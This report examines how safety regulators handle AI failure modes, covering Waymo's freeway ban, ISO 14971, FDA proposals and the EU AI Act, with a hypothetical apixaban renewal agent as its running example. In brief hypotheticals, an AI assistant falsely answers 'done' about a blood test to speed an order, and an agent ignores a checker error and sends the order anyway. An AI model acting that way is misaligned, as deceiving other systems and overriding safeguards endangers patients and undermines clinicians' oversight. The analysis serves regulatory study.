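Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents, so including them in an analysis would not change the rate of injury crashes. That rate can be accurate even though the failure mode is real. A crash rate measures harm that has already happened, and it pools every mile, including many on city streets unaffected by freeway construction. It also does not show who bears the risk. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 10,000 miles and drives into one closure in a hundred. That is one incursion per million miles, which sounds rare, but for people working behind the cones, one in every hundred approaching cars enters the closed lane.

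Whether California was right depends on the acceptance criterion. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban could cause more injuries by putting passengers back in ordinary cars, and positive risk balance would favour letting Waymo continue. But road workers would bear the added risk while passengers got most of the benefit. The published crash totals don't show whether Waymo's cars are safer on freeways, because they combine all kinds of road. And since the failures recurred after a fix, the department had reason to doubt that Waymo understood their cause. A temporary ban seems reasonable on that evidence.

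These failures were at least partly foreseeable, since any driver knows that freeways have construction zones. But Waymo apparently didn't know well enough which arrangements of cones, signs and nearby traffic would send its cars into those zones. A maker can therefore list a hazard while many of its triggering conditions remain unknown, and a regulator who checks only the list of hazards would be satisfied too early.

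The July filing describes the failure, counts the incidents and explains what the new software changes, but gives no test results for that software. A regulator could have asked for those results, and for the number of closures Waymo's cars had met since the June update and the share they had entered. The closure figures would have been much more useful than another million miles on city streets. They would still help now, because a count of eleven incidents alone doesn't show whether the June update failed completely or helped but not enough.

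### What driving has and an agent lacks

ISO 21448 expects makers to specify a system's operating domain, meaning the conditions in which it may drive, such as road types, speeds and weather. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that when one of Waymo's empty cars drove into floodwater on 20 April, the company that same day excluded places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. This reduced the risk before Waymo had a final fix. The freeway ban worked in the same way.

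A clinic can do this with its agent's actions, for example by removing apixaban from the list of drugs. It has much less control over the agent's inputs, because patients can write anything and the clinic cannot tell in advance which messages will cause trouble. "Do not renew for patients whose situation is unusual" is a sensible rule, but the agent would have to judge what is unusual. An office agent with access to a company's email, files and calendar has an even vaguer domain.

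Driving also has a convenient unit of exposure, the mile. A mile on a wet city street differs from a mile on a dry freeway, but engineers can sort miles by road and weather and count each kind. A clinic could likewise sort prescription renewals by drug, patient age and number of other medicines, but if researchers divided the Utah trial's first nine months of requests this way, some groups would contain only a handful of patients. For the office agent, even the unit is unclear, since one task may be to move a meeting and the next to reorganise ten years of contracts.

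People also largely agree on what a crash is. It happens at a specific time and place, someone usually notices, and police or insurers often record it, so Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers. But if the agent renews an old dose, the harm may appear weeks later in another hospital, where nobody connects it with the renewal. A stroke after a refused refill might have happened anyway. To claim that the agent does better than its doctors, the clinic would have to follow up its patients and measure how often the doctors make the same mistakes.

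Even with road vehicles, counting crashes would have missed the closed-lane incidents. They came to light because a car among traffic cones is easy to see. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that one video of a Waymo trying to pass the police went viral. When an agent renews a prescription without noticing the ibuprofen, no passer-by can see the mistake. If the patient happens not to bleed, the trace is the only record of the near miss, and someone at the clinic has to read it.

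## Medical devices: ISO 14971 and the 2026 guidance that leaves out language models

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, covers medical products from syringes to software. ISO confirmed it in March 2025, so it is still the current edition. It would apply to the clinic's prescription agent wherever the law treats the agent as a medical device. Unlike IEC 61508, it sets no maximum failure rate. Makers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk and can proceed even when nobody can estimate how often a failure will happen, although special rules then apply.

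### From intended use to hazardous situations

The maker starts by writing down what the device is for, who will use it, on which patients and where. The maker then considers foreseeable misuse. *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), which is India's unchanged adoption of ISO's guide to the standard, ISO/TR 24971, gives the example of a single-use device. The maker prints a warning against reuse, and a usability test shows that people understand it but that some will reuse the device anyway. The maker then has to assess the risk of reuse. A better warning may not be enough, so the maker may need to change the design, for example by making a syringe that destroys itself after one injection.

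A patient might falsely tell the prescription agent that she has had her blood test, because she knows that answering "no" will delay her tablets. That is predictable human behaviour, so the maker should plan for it.

The maker then lists hazards and works out the sequences of events that could expose someone to them. As with the kettle, a sequence doesn't have to include a fault. The guide provides a long list of questions to help with this, but warns against using it as a checklist. It also recommends reading incident reports on similar devices.

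The maker should also set its criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses anything. Otherwise it could adjust the limit to fit the results.

### Splitting the probability in two

A hazardous situation often arises only after several events, and many people exposed to one are not harmed. Manufacturers can therefore estimate the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm.

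The guide's example is a live wire under the cover of an electrical device. The insulation cracks (1 in 100) and falls off (1 in 10), the user switches the device on so that the bare wire carries 220 volts (1 in 10), and the user opens the cover (1 in 10). P1 is the product of these probabilities, or 1 in 100,000. P2 depends on the harm: 1 in 10 for discomfort, 1 in 100 for a burn and 1 in 1,000 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives a probability of death of 1 in 100 million.

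This multiplication works only if the events are independent. The maker of the prescription agent therefore can't treat the interaction checker as an independent safeguard, because the checker relies on what the agent has read.

The split is useful because P1 and P2 need different evidence. For the agent, P2 is a medical question that doctors can study without knowing anything about language models. P1 depends on how often the agent makes a particular mistake. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists software failure as a case where probability is hard to estimate, and experts haven't agreed on a method for predicting how often systematic faults will occur.

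If the maker can estimate only one of the two probabilities, it can set the other to 1, the worst case. This helps when the known probability is so low that the risk is negligible even then, or so high that the maker clearly has to act. If the maker can't estimate the probability of harm, it has to judge the risk by severity alone. It should then try to make the hazardous situation impossible or stop it from leading to harm. If it can do neither, it should make the harm less severe.

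Rating risks by severity alone is cautious but makes them hard to prioritise. Almost any mistake with apixaban could be fatal, so a misread abbreviation and a duplicated order would both get the top rating, even if one happened a thousand times as often. A severity-only rule is more useful as a reason to add safeguards that work regardless of what the software does.

### Reducing the risk, and judging what is left

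ISO 14971 ranks the ways to reduce risk, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and instructions. For example, a software failure in a ventilator could push air into the patient's lungs at too high a pressure. The best solution is a blower too weak to produce a dangerous pressure. The next best is a valve that releases the excess, and the last is an instruction to use only the maker's own hose. The weak blower and the valve protect the patient even from software faults that nobody has found yet.

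The maker has to verify that each measure is in place and, separately, that it works. It also has to look for new risks that the measure creates. If a risk is still too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the maker can weigh it against the benefit to patients, but not against commercial benefits.

The maker then judges the device's overall residual risk. Adding up the individual risks won't work, according to the guide, because the harms differ in kind and some of the probabilities are little better than guesses. It recommends expert judgement, preferably with help from people who didn't design the device. It also describes problems that appear only when someone looks at all the measures together. For example, an X-ray machine's manual could tell staff never to leave an unconscious patient unattended and also to stand behind a screen while taking the image. Each instruction makes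 sense, but staff may be unable to follow both.

The standard also requires a check that risk control is complete. The check covers only the hazardous situations the maker has already identified, so it does not solve the problem of missing failure modes.

New risks can turn up in use, so the maker's duties continue after the sale. The maker must ask users for feedback as well as collect complaints, and look for trends in both. A familiar device may need little monitoring, while an innovative one may need follow-up studies of patients. The prescription agent clearly belongs with the innovative devices.

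### One row of a risk file

The records of this work go into a risk management file, which must link each hazard to its analysis, its controls and the remaining risk. The following row covers one hazard of the prescription agent. The numbers are invented, and the ratings come from example scales in the guide.

| Cell | Entry | Evidence or guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Renew apixaban for adults who already take it | Evidence: the maker decides this |
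| Hazard | Apixaban and ibuprofen together increase bleeding | Evidence: a known drug interaction |
| Sequence of events | Patient buys ibuprofen and mentions it at the end of a long message; agent overlooks it; checker gets an incomplete list; pharmacy supplies apixaban | Guess: plausible, but nobody has observed it in this agent |
| Hazardous situation | Patient keeps taking both drugs | Evidence: follows if the sequence occurs |
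| Harm and severity | Stomach bleed that needs hospital treatment; "serious" | Evidence: medical knowledge |
| P1 | 1 in 20 renewals: the share of patients taking ibuprofen, assuming that agent and pharmacist always miss it | Guess, with worst-case assumptions |
| P2 | 1 in 100 per renewal | Guess: studies of patients taking both drugs could replace it |
| Risk before control | 1 in 2,000 renewals; "probable" | Guess |
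| Control | Patient ticks her painkillers on a form that goes straight to the checker | Evidence: an inspector can see it |
| Effectiveness | 9 in 10 ibuprofen users tick the box, and the checker then blocks the order | Guess about the patients; evidence for the checker once tested |
| Residual risk | 1 in 20,000 renewals; "occasional" | Guess |
| New risk from the control | A blocked patient runs out of apixaban and has a stroke | Evidence that it can happen; its frequency is a guess |
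| Decision | Acceptable if the maker's criteria allow "serious" and "occasional" | Neither: a judgement |
| Monitoring | Staff read a sample of apixaban traces and ask patients about painkillers a month later | Neither: a plan |

The evidence is mostly about medicine and the simple software around the agent. The row has no measured number for the agent itself, so it uses a worst-case assumption. If the maker had instead assumed that the agent overlooks ibuprofen once in a hundred times, the risk would have been 1 in 200,000 even without the form. That is two categories lower, solely because of the assumption. A regulator who sees a low rating should ask which number produced it.

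The form reduces the risk and also makes it easier to measure. The risk used to depend on how often a language model overlooks a sentence, which varies with how patients write. It now depends on how many people tick a box, which the maker can measure by watching a few hundred ibuprofen users fill in the form.

The risk category also depends on the unit, and the guide lets makers count per use, per hour or per patient. A patient who renews four times a year has a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000, so counting per patient per year moves the residual risk from "occasional" back to "probable" even though her danger is the same. A regulator should therefore fix the unit before makers fill in any rows.

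The row also leaves out a comparison with doctors. The patient was taking both drugs before she wrote, and a busy doctor might have renewed her apixaban without asking about painkillers.

### What the 2026 specification adds

ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, its guidance on machine learning in medical devices, on 17 June. The specification goes through ISO 14971 clause by clause and explains what to consider when a device contains a trained model, but it adds no requirements to the standard.

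According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, the most practical part of the specification is a table of 15 example hazards. Each row gives a foreseeable sequence of events, the hazardous situation, the harm and possible controls. The examples include poor data, bias, users who trust the device too much, and overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. The specification also has a catalogue of questions for finding hazards. NSF notes that it rarely explains how to measure a problem. For example, it mentions thresholds for detecting a decline in performance but doesn't develop them.

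The specification also has a six-level autonomy scale, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. Autonomy matters because people who do less of a task themselves may notice less and be slower to step in. In the last stage of the Utah trial, physicians review only a small share of renewals, so for most patients no physician could step in before the order goes out.

The guidance on changes after release separates three options, which ISO defined in an August 2025 draft. In retraining, the maker recalculates the model's parameters with new training data and can test the result on new test data, which must not overlap with the training data. In concept improvement, the maker revisits the model's design and the criteria it has to meet, and repeats most of the development work. In continuous learning, the model keeps adjusting to the patients it is used on. For devices that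 need retraining to stay safe, the maker should decide beforehand what would trigger it, and may also plan how to return to an earlier version.

An agent built on another company's language model can change in ways that don't fit these options well. The supplier may replace the model, an engineer may rewrite the agent's instructions, or the agent may add a note to its memory. The agent's old test results may then no longer hold, even though the company selling it hasn't retrained anything. A regulator could require the seller to treat each change as a possible new version and to name in advance the tests it will repeat.

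ISO's second draft, from February 2026, added that isolated, unforeseen failures can always occur, even after good development work, and that makers should include "silent" failures in the overall residual risk. A silent failure is one the device doesn't report to its user, as when the prescription agent overlooks ibuprofen and confirms the renewal as usual. The draft gives no method for estimating such failures, but a maker who follows it can't base the final judgement only on the risks listed in the file.

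### The devices it leaves out

According to ISO's (2026) description of its scope, the published specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. The August 2025 draft did not include this exclusion and even mentioned generative AI in its introduction. The exclusion was in the February 2026 draft, less than four months before publication.

NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky" and self-contradictory, because language models are machine-learning models trained on data and so meet the specification's own definition. But a document can define a broad category and cover only part of it without contradicting itself. The stronger objection is practical, because it is hard to tell whether the exclusion applies to some devices. A maker can restrict a language model to a few fixed answers and use it as a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories.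 Other devices use generative methods only to remove noise from images. NSF expects makers of such devices to decide for themselves whether the exclusion applies and to justify the decision in their risk files.

The scope clause is awkward because it excludes the prescription agent even if the model can only answer "renew" or "pass to a clinician". Testers could compare those answers with a panel of doctors' answers, much as they test a program that looks for tumours in scans. If the model also reads free text, chooses which records to open and writes to patients, that comparison covers only part of what it does.

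There is still a good case for the exclusion. NSF notes that the specification assumes a limited range of outputs, a known correct answer, criteria that testers can check and inputs that don't vary too much. A prescription agent that writes its own messages fits none of these assumptions well. The specification also relies on keeping test data separate from training data, and a company that licenses a language model usually can't find out whether its test cases were in the training data. If ISO had included language models without new methods, a maker could have cited every clause of the specification and appeared to control risks it had barely examined. Waiting for those methods would have delayed guidance that most makers of machine-learning devices can use now.

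ISO 14971 still applies to devices that the guidance excludes. The maker of the prescription agent would have to complete every step of the process, with less help than the maker of a scan reader, whose failures are easier to study. Much of the guidance would also suit the agent. For example, one check in the February draft is to submit a patient's record, change only the age or gender, submit it again and compare the results. That works just as well on a language model, provided testers repeat it enough times to allow for answers that vary by chance. A regulator could reasonably ask makers of language-model devices to work through the 15 hazards and the questions as a minimum, and then to explain what the specification's assumptions leave uncovered.

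### What the FDA's draft asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* on 7 January 2025. It describes what makers should submit before they sell a device that contains AI. The draft covers AI models in general, with no exception for language models.

In the section on risk assessment, the FDA asks for a risk management file with a plan, an assessment and a report. It refers makers to ISO 14971 and to AAMI CR34971, an American guide to applying that standard to AI. It also says makers should identify hazards both in normal use and when the device has a fault, and calculate the risk in each condition. The FDA took that instruction from a rule it issued in 1996, and it is hard to apply to a trained model. If a model reads 99 messages correctly and misses the ibuprofen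 in the next, the miss could count as a fault or as the normal behaviour of a model with 99% accuracy. The maker should include it in the file either way. Makers also may not always be able to calculate the risk, and in its guide ISO tells them to fall back on severity when they can't estimate a probability.

The draft puts more emphasis on risks from missing or unclear information than ISO's general guide does. Users may not know that a device does worse on some forms of a disease, or may be unable to tell that it has stopped performing as expected. If the prescription agent tells a clinician "no interactions found", she may assume that the checker covered every drug the patient takes. If the message also listed the drugs checked, she could see that ibuprofen was missing. The assessment should cover the whole period of use, including installation and maintaining performance over time. In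 the labelling section, the FDA also asks makers to describe all known limitations, even those too minor for a formal warning.

The risk section sets no failure rate and no minimum number of tests. A maker could follow it closely and still submit a file in which the most important probabilities are guesses. The FDA could fix much of this problem by asking makers to label each estimate as measured, taken from the literature or assumed.

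The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, include finalising it and drafting separate advice on generative AI. The agency has also proposed testing generative devices for competency. The final guidance will only recommend a method, and a maker can use another that satisfies the law.

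## The FDA's 2026 proposal to test generative devices for competency

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA asks whether it should test what a generative AI device can do, much as medical boards test doctors. This would be closer to an examination than to a list of failure modes. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Formal policy could take years. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington.

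The FDA has hardly any precedent for authorising generative devices. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the agency has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that is generative. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a borderline case, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to the patient but a fixed protocol to make decisions. The protocol resembles the simple limits that TR 5469 recommends putting around an AI.

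### Why the FDA wants another method

Makers usually test medical software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. A dose calculator that accepts 200 body weights and five drugs has 1,000 possible inputs, so a tester could try them all. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a passage in which the FDA says methods made for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, because the range may be too large to test. Patients can write to the prescription agent in any words they like, and it may answer the same message differently on different days, so testers may be unable to try every exchange, just as nobody tests doctors on every patient they might meet.

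The FDA is right about the testing, but a manufacturer can list failure modes without trying every input. The maker of the prescription agent can start from a harm, such as a bleed caused by taking apixaban with ibuprofen, and work back to the mistakes that could lead to it. The FDA's argument is therefore a good reason to add new tests, but it gives little reason to drop the list.

### Two axes of risk

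The FDA would first place each device function on a grid. One axis shows how independently the function acts, in four steps from giving information to acting alone. The other shows how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high. Prescribing antibiotics autonomously for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

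The clinic's agent would occupy several places on the grid:

| What the agent does | Independence | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what a mild steroid cream is for | Information only | Limited |
| Tells a patient whether to stop apixaban before a dental appointment | Information that directs action | Severe |
| Prepares an apixaban renewal for a physician to approve | Action under supervision | Severe |
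| Renews the steroid cream by itself | Autonomous action | Limited |
| Renews apixaban by itself | Autonomous action | Severe |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to the dental advice would not move it to a lower step. In the Utah trial, the agent's renewals move from supervised to autonomous after the first 250 patients, even if the software doesn't change, because physicians stop checking orders before they go out.

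Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971. The comparison is only partly right, because independence affects whether anyone catches an error but not how often the device makes one. An agent that errs ten times as often as its competitor would therefore sit in the same place on the grid. That is acceptable as long as the FDA uses the grid only to decide how much evidence to ask for.

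### The examination

The first part of the assessment is benchmarking, or running the device through large numbers of prepared cases without real patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper, the last of which applies only to agents. The right-hand column gives examples of what each could mean for the prescription agent.

| Area | Element | Possible test case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | A patient on apixaban mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding |
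| Safety | Staying within its role | A patient pleads for an opioid that is not on the list |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | The record contains two different doses without dates |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | A patient takes ibuprofen with apixaban |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | A patient takes "something for my knees" |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | The record gives a body weight of 700 kg |
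| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A patient who reads poorly has to understand a refusal |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Testers reword the same request 50 times |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Patients write in different dialects |
| Agentic | Planning and use of tools | The interaction checker returns an error just before the agent sends an order |

Refusing too often and sending too many patients to hospital also count as failures. The maker has to test the finished device with its instructions, tools and safeguards, because a score for the underlying language model is weak evidence of how the product performs. The maker also has to set the pass criteria in advance and use graders who are independent of both itself and the model's developer. A language model could be a grader if it meets the same conditions.

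The FDA names several weaknesses of public test sets. A model may have seen the questions in training, scores may be so high that they no longer separate good devices from bad ones, and the cases may not resemble real patients. WSGR, another law firm, reports that the FDA is asking whether independent organisations could keep test sets hidden from makers. That would help keep the questions out of training data, at least until a set has been in use long enough to leak.

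The ten elements are also a rough list of ways a device can fail. "Use of tools", for example, covers the possibility that an agent ignores an error message and sends the order anyway. The FDA would replace each maker's own list with a common one that is broader and much less detailed.

### Trying the device in a clinic

Benchmarks may miss problems that appear only with real users, so the second part is clinical confirmation. The FDA describes five approaches with increasing rigour:

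1. Testers run the device on past cases.
2. The device works alongside staff in "shadow deployment", but nobody acts on its outputs.
3. Actors play patients.
4. Clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, which follows patients from the start.

Not every device would need the last of these. A shadow trial would suit an agent that only reads records, but it would work less well for one that asks patients questions, because no patient would see or answer them.

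The FDA also has to decide what standard a device must meet. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, the agency might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". WSGR adds a third possibility, the care a patient would get without the device. The choice matters a lot for prescription renewals, because an agent slightly worse than a careful doctor could still prevent strokes if patients would otherwise run out of apixaban while waiting for an appointment.

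An agent that renews apixaban on its own ranks near the top of both axes, so by the FDA's reasoning it should need the most evidence, presumably including the agentic tests, a prospective study and close monitoring. But according to Covington, the paper doesn't say what evidence each part of the grid requires or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of medical device. It also doesn't settle which functions count as devices. Lenz finds a more basic gap in that the FDA doesn't explain how makers should derive their pass criteria. In the stop-sign example for ISO/PAS 8800, a reviewer could trace a required score back to the number of signs a car may miss. The maker of the prescription agent would have no comparable way to show why the agent should catch 99% of mentions of ibuprofen instead of 99.9%.

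### Less certainty before sale, more checks afterwards

After a device goes on sale, its maker could repeat the benchmarks at set intervals and after changes. Independent clinicians could review samples of real cases. The maker could also watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients, data or the model change.

The FDA then asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if makers monitor the device more closely once it is on sale. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and has lobbied for this trade-off since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. This argument is serious because real use is the best place to find failure modes missing from the maker's list.

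But monitoring helps only if it finds these failures. Suppose the agent renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and overlooks ibuprofen in one renewal out of 2,000. If clinicians review a random 5%, the lowest share allowed in the last stage of the Utah trial, they will see such a case about once every 40 months. Pooling the reviews from 100 similar clinics would cut the wait to about 12 days, but reviewers would still miss 19 of every 20 cases. They would catch far more by reading every apixaban renewal in which the patient mentioned a painkiller, but they can choose those cases only if someone has already identified the failure mode. Good monitoring therefore depends partly on the list that competency tests are supposed to replace.

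Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill gaps in the evidence, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. The FDA is already trying a version of the idea in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot can collect real-world data while exempt from the requirement for authorisation before sale. One of them, Limbic, provides therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

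Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards looks reasonable for steroid creams. It is much harder to justify for apixaban, because correcting the software cannot undo a bleed. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to impose controls after sale. Until it has them, it would be giving up evidence it can demand now for monitoring it may be unable to enforce.

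### When the underlying model changes

A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Covington traces the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them.

These plans work best when the maker controls the changes. The FDA asks how makers should detect updates made by a language model's supplier. Innolitics suggests a contract that fixes the model's version and requires notice of changes. It has also proposed rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes. The plan's tests should include some new exploratory ones, since the old cases reflect the old model's weaknesses.

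The FDA also suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer of a language model would give the FDA a file of confidential information about it, which device makers could cite in their own applications with the developer's permission. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to a capsule manufacturer showing the FDA a secret recipe without revealing it to the drug company. Innolitics reports that the file could cover the origin of the training data, known failure modes in health care, results for different patient groups and a commitment to announce updates. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their devices are safe and effective.

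Master files would give the FDA some of the training information that device makers usually can't get. But because the files are confidential, device makers might not learn about a model's known failure modes. If a developer knows that its model sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, the maker of a prescription agent that uses the model needs that information at least as much as the FDA does. Known failure modes should therefore go to device makers too, even if the training data stays secret. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" information, but it could create one by asking for more testing when a device relies on a model without a master file.

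### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses including device makers and AI developers, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It worries that a small difference in how a company describes its product could lead to a much larger burden, and that companies would then design around the boundaries. This concern is realistic, because a company could move its agent from "autonomous" to "supervised" by paying a physician to approve 300 outputs an hour, which leaves 12 seconds to review each one.

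The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would rather the tests covered specific tasks and established where a system works reliably, where it doesn't and what remains uncertain. The Chamber is a business lobby, but the tests it prefers would come closer to characterising failure modes than an overall examination result would.

Groups representing clinicians and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, since developers are best equipped to evaluate their products, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. That makes sense for testing before sale, but after sale the clinic is more likely than the developer to learn that a patient had a bleed, so the clinic would at least have to report what happened. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist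 at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose. In an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients asked for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules.

### What an examination reveals about rare failures

Some doctors want to go further than the FDA. *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues to license AI tools in a similar way to physicians. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) objects to treating software like a doctor, since no program holds a licence or takes on professional duties. That objection is about who is responsible for a mistake. A separate problem is how much regulators can learn from a good examination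 result about the mistakes a device will make.

A medical exam tests only some of a doctor's abilities, and examiners rely on the skills and limits that people share. A doctor who can explain why apixaban and ibuprofen are dangerous together can almost certainly also read the last line of a patient's letter, so examiners don't test that. A language model may have one ability without the other. It could answer pharmacology questions better than the examiners and still send the wrong instruction to a record system because of an unusual date format. Every clinic that uses the same agent is also exposed to the same faults, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes. A test of a thousand typical requests would have about a 60% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 2,000 requests.

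Supporters of competency testing can fairly reply that nobody has a complete list of a doctor's failure modes either, and patients accept treatment anyway. Testers can also give a device a far harder examination than any human could take. They could give it 100,000 cases, reword each one, include many rare drug combinations and repeat everything after an update. They would have a trace of every mistake, and one correction could reach all clinics at once.

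This makes competency tests much more informative for software than for people, but only about the conditions testers think to vary. A high score is therefore not enough when an agent acts alone and could cause severe harm.

The tests would be more useful if the FDA asked for the failed cases as well as the score. If the agent passes 970 cases out of 1,000, the maker could begin to characterise its failures by sorting the other 30 into failure modes. The maker could then look for each mode's triggering condition by changing one detail at a time, for example by moving the mention of ibuprofen from the end of the message to the beginning.

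## The EU AI Act: known and reasonably foreseeable risks

Article 9 of the EU AI Act already requires makers of high-risk AI systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, while the FDA is still asking whether to examine AI devices. The Act doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable", so regulators will have to decide how much to require. On a lenient reading, a maker can stop looking once a competent team has searched properly, while on a strict one it has to account for every failure that researchers have published.

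The European Commission considers the Act's definitions broad enough to cover agents, so a high-risk agent must meet the same requirements as any other high-risk system. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. If a company sold the clinic's prescription agent in Europe, it would probably be high-risk as a medical device.

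### Later deadlines, and no exemption for medical devices

These requirements don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, delayed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

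In the spring, Parliament wanted to move medical devices, machinery and other products to Section B of the Act, as Nannini and colleagues reported at the time. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply directly to Section B products, and Article 9 isn't one of them, according to the text kept by ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, mentions only the move of machinery, so Article 9 still appears to cover medical devices.

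The Commission can now lift requirements of the AI Act where another EU law already contains equivalent rules for AI. It has until 2 August 2028 to clarify how this will work, the same day the requirements start to apply to devices. A device maker may therefore have to prepare for Article 9 without knowing whether all of it will apply.

According to Orrick, stand-alone systems on sale before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

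### The four steps

The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, describes risk management as a cycle that continues for as long as the system is in use:

| Step | What the maker considers | Example for the prescription agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and analyse | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use | The agent overlooks ibuprofen in a long message |
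| Estimate and evaluate | Risks in intended use and in foreseeable misuse | Some patients falsely say they have had a blood test |
| Learn from use | Other risks that appear in monitoring data | The agent misreads the labels of a new pharmacy chain |
| Reduce | Targeted measures against the identified risks | Patients tick their painkillers on a form |

The Act's cycle allows for gaps in the first list of risks. Once monitoring reveals a failure that nobody had thought of, it is a known risk, and the maker has to include it in the next round.

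The article gives makers only a weak argument that they must assess misuse but need not act on it. It requires measures to address the risks identified in intended use, and mentions misuse only under evaluation. However, a later paragraph requires makers to reduce the risks they have "identified and evaluated" anywhere in the cycle.

The definition of misuse on the European Commission's *Article 3* page includes use that may result from foreseeable interaction with other AI systems. Suppose a patient tells her AI assistant to renew her levothyroxine prescription. The clinic's agent asks about her last blood test, and the assistant answers "done", because any other answer would delay the order. Both programs have worked more or less as their designers intended, and the patient gets the tablets without the test. Now that many people use such assistants, the maker of the clinic's agent would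 find it hard to call this unforeseeable.

### What the maker can leave out, and what it can accept

Article 9 covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information. It does not cover a pharmacist handing over the wrong box, because the agent's maker could not reduce that risk in either way.

A broad reading of this limit would excuse the failures that people understand least, such as a language model occasionally overlooking a sentence. Even if nobody knows how to prevent that, the maker can take apixaban off the list of drugs, add the painkiller form, or tell the clinic how often the agent misses something. Makers can reduce almost any failure of the agent itself in one of these ways, so the exclusion should rarely apply to such failures.

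The remaining risk must then be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article doesn't say who judges. Nannini and colleagues expect nearly all stand-alone systems to go through internal control, in which the maker checks its own compliance, so the maker will usually be the judge. An outside body has to assess AI in products such as medical devices, so the maker of the prescription agent would have to convince that body that the remaining risk is acceptable.

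Article 9 ranks ways to reduce risk much as ISO 14971 does, but unlike ISO 14971 it doesn't mention benefits. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann compares the article with a safety engineering rule that a maker must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to what it achieves. He thinks a maker could also defend a remaining risk by pointing to the system's benefits. But Article 9 requires design changes "in as far as technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost, which sounds stricter than Teichmann's reading.

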